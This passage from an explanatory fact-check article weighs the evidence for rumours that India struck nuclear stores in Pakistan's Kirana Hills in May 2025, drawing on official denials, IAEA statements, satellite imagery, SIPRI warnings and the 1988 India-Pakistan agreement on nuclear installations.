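Other posts claimed that people were leaving their villages. The Quint checked these claims and rated them false.

### What the denials covered

At a briefing on 12 May, a journalist asked Air Marshal A.K. Bharti whether India had hit Kirana Hills. He thanked the journalist for telling him that the hills housed a nuclear installation and said, "we did not know about it". He added, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there."

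The thanks were evidently sarcastic, which made it easier to treat the denial as a joke too. The EurAsian Times reports that some users thought India was hiding the strike to avoid condemnation. By that reasoning, either an admission or a denial would have supported the rumour.

India would have had good reason to deny such a strike, so Bharti's statement alone cannot settle the question. Vinayak Bhat's *Precision, Perfection and Accuracy have been Hallmarks of IAF Golden Strikes* (2025) is slight evidence in his favour. Bhat credits the air force with hitting more than 25 targets, including Sargodha, but mentions the Kirana Hills only in connection with the old cold tests. He would have had reason to praise a successful strike there, unless he was following the official line.

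According to the Indian news site Firstpost, Fredrik Dahl, a spokesman for the UN's nuclear watchdog, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Times of India that there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan". The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025), The Wire and The Express Tribune's *IAEA refutes Indian media reports of radiation leak in Pakistan* (2025) report that the agency gave much the same answer to three other news organisations. All four answers repeat one finding, so they do not count as separate checks.

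The agency said it based its answer on the information available to it. It does not inspect Pakistan's weapon stores, so it might not have known about a small spill inside a military tunnel. A release large enough to make villagers ill would have been much harder to hide, especially from India, whose foreign ministry also rejected the claims.

But the IAEA's answer was about radiation, and a missile could have exploded on a bare hillside, or even damaged a tunnel entrance, without releasing any.

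### The satellite image of the hills

On 18 July the imagery analyst Damien Symon posted a Google Earth image of the Sargodha area taken in June. He marked repaired runways at the airbase and what he called "the impact location of India's strike on Kirana Hills". Business Today suggested that India might have fired a calibrated warning shot. India TV's *Damien Symon, geo-intelligence expert, claims India targeted Pakistan's Kirana Hills* (2025) reported that the image appeared to confirm a missile strike. Both articles rely on Symon's reading of the image.

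A fresh mark in a June image could show that something had disturbed the ground. To connect it with the fighting, an analyst would need images from just before and just after 10 May, and to rule out ordinary causes such as quarrying. A crater of the right shape that appeared between 9 and 11 May would be strong evidence of an explosion.

It would still not show whose weapon had exploded or what its target was. India could have aimed at the hills, or Pakistani air defences could have damaged a missile on its way to the airbase. A BrahMos at top speed covers 8 kilometres in little more than eight seconds. A Pakistani air defence missile could also have fallen there.

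India may have hit somewhere on the hills, but the claim that it hit nuclear weapons is so far unsupported. Symon's post identified only a point of impact, not a nuclear store. If better images proved that India had deliberately hit the hills, Bharti's denial would be false, but the claim about a nuclear store would still need separate evidence, such as a collapsed tunnel entrance or signs of a recovery operation. Even that evidence would not show what was inside.

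### SIPRI's warnings

In a June 2025 SIPRI warning about the conflict, nuclear specialist Matt Korda said that strikes on "nuclear-related military infrastructure", combined with "third-party disinformation", had "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025) quotes him accurately, but its headline overstates his claim, which was that they risked a nuclear crisis, not that they nearly caused one.

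Korda did not identify the third parties or give an example of their disinformation. He probably meant people outside the two governments. If he had the Kirana Hills in mind, the dates weaken his argument. The aircraft story, the forged notice and the coordinated posts about a leak all appeared after the ceasefire on the evening of 10 May, too late to influence decisions during the fighting. The earlier video and other false reports could have influenced those decisions, though no public evidence shows that they did. In remarks quoted by Dawn, Korda made the broader point that miscalculation is more likely "when disinformation is rife".

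The rumour would have been more dangerous two days earlier. Pakistan's leaders could have asked their guards whether the store was intact, but India's leaders would have found it harder to check. A convincing Pakistani notice might have persuaded them that Pakistan believed its arsenal was under attack. They might then have expected Pakistan to disperse or use its weapons, and mistaken routine movements for preparations to do so. The story came up in a question at the State Department within three days, but that does not show that American officials believed it.

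SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) states that India attacked air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles", but that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The press release does not list the bases, but Sargodha, with its F-16s, is an obvious candidate.

Republic World presented this as a revelation that the bases were connected to Pakistan's nuclear weapons infrastructure. It also cited reports that India had targeted a nuclear command centre at Nur Khan, although the SPD's headquarters is outside the base. SIPRI's finding doesn't support that claim or the story about Kirana Hills, because a dual-capable base may have no warheads nearby.

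### The 1988 agreement

India and Pakistan have an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, signed on 31 December 1988 and in force since January 1991. Pakistan had feared for much of the 1980s that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

Each country promises not to take, encourage or join in any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations or facilities. These include power and research reactors, and plants that make fuel, enrich uranium, separate isotopes or reprocess used fuel. The definition also covers any other installation with "fresh or irradiated nuclear fuel and materials in any form", and places that store significant quantities of radioactive material.

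Every 1 January, the two governments exchange lists of their installations, with the latitude and longitude of each. The exchanges began in 1992, and the 34th took place on 1 January 2025, four months before the fighting. The lists are confidential, and the agreement provides for no inspections to check them.

Whether the agreement protects a particular military site depends mainly on what is kept there:

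- **Weapon stores:** A store holding warheads or their plutonium or uranium cores contains nuclear material, so the wording appears to cover it. But a government has good reason to leave such a store off its list, since listing it would give its enemy the coordinates.
- **Airbases:** A runway or hangar is not a nuclear installation just because its aircraft could carry nuclear bombs. If SIPRI is right that Pakistan has no deployed warheads, the agreement did not protect the airbase at Sargodha.
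- **Command headquarters:** An office that controls nuclear weapons but holds no nuclear material is outside the definition. The agreement therefore would not have barred India from attacking the SPD's headquarters.

If warheads are stored in the Kirana Hills, a deliberate attack on the storage site would probably have broken the agreement, even if Pakistan had never listed the site. The ban applies to nuclear installations in general and does not mention the lists. India could have replied that it did not know what was there and so had not aimed at a nuclear installation. A stray missile or a warning shot at an empty slope would be harder to call a breach, because the agreement bans actions *aimed at* causing damage to an installation.
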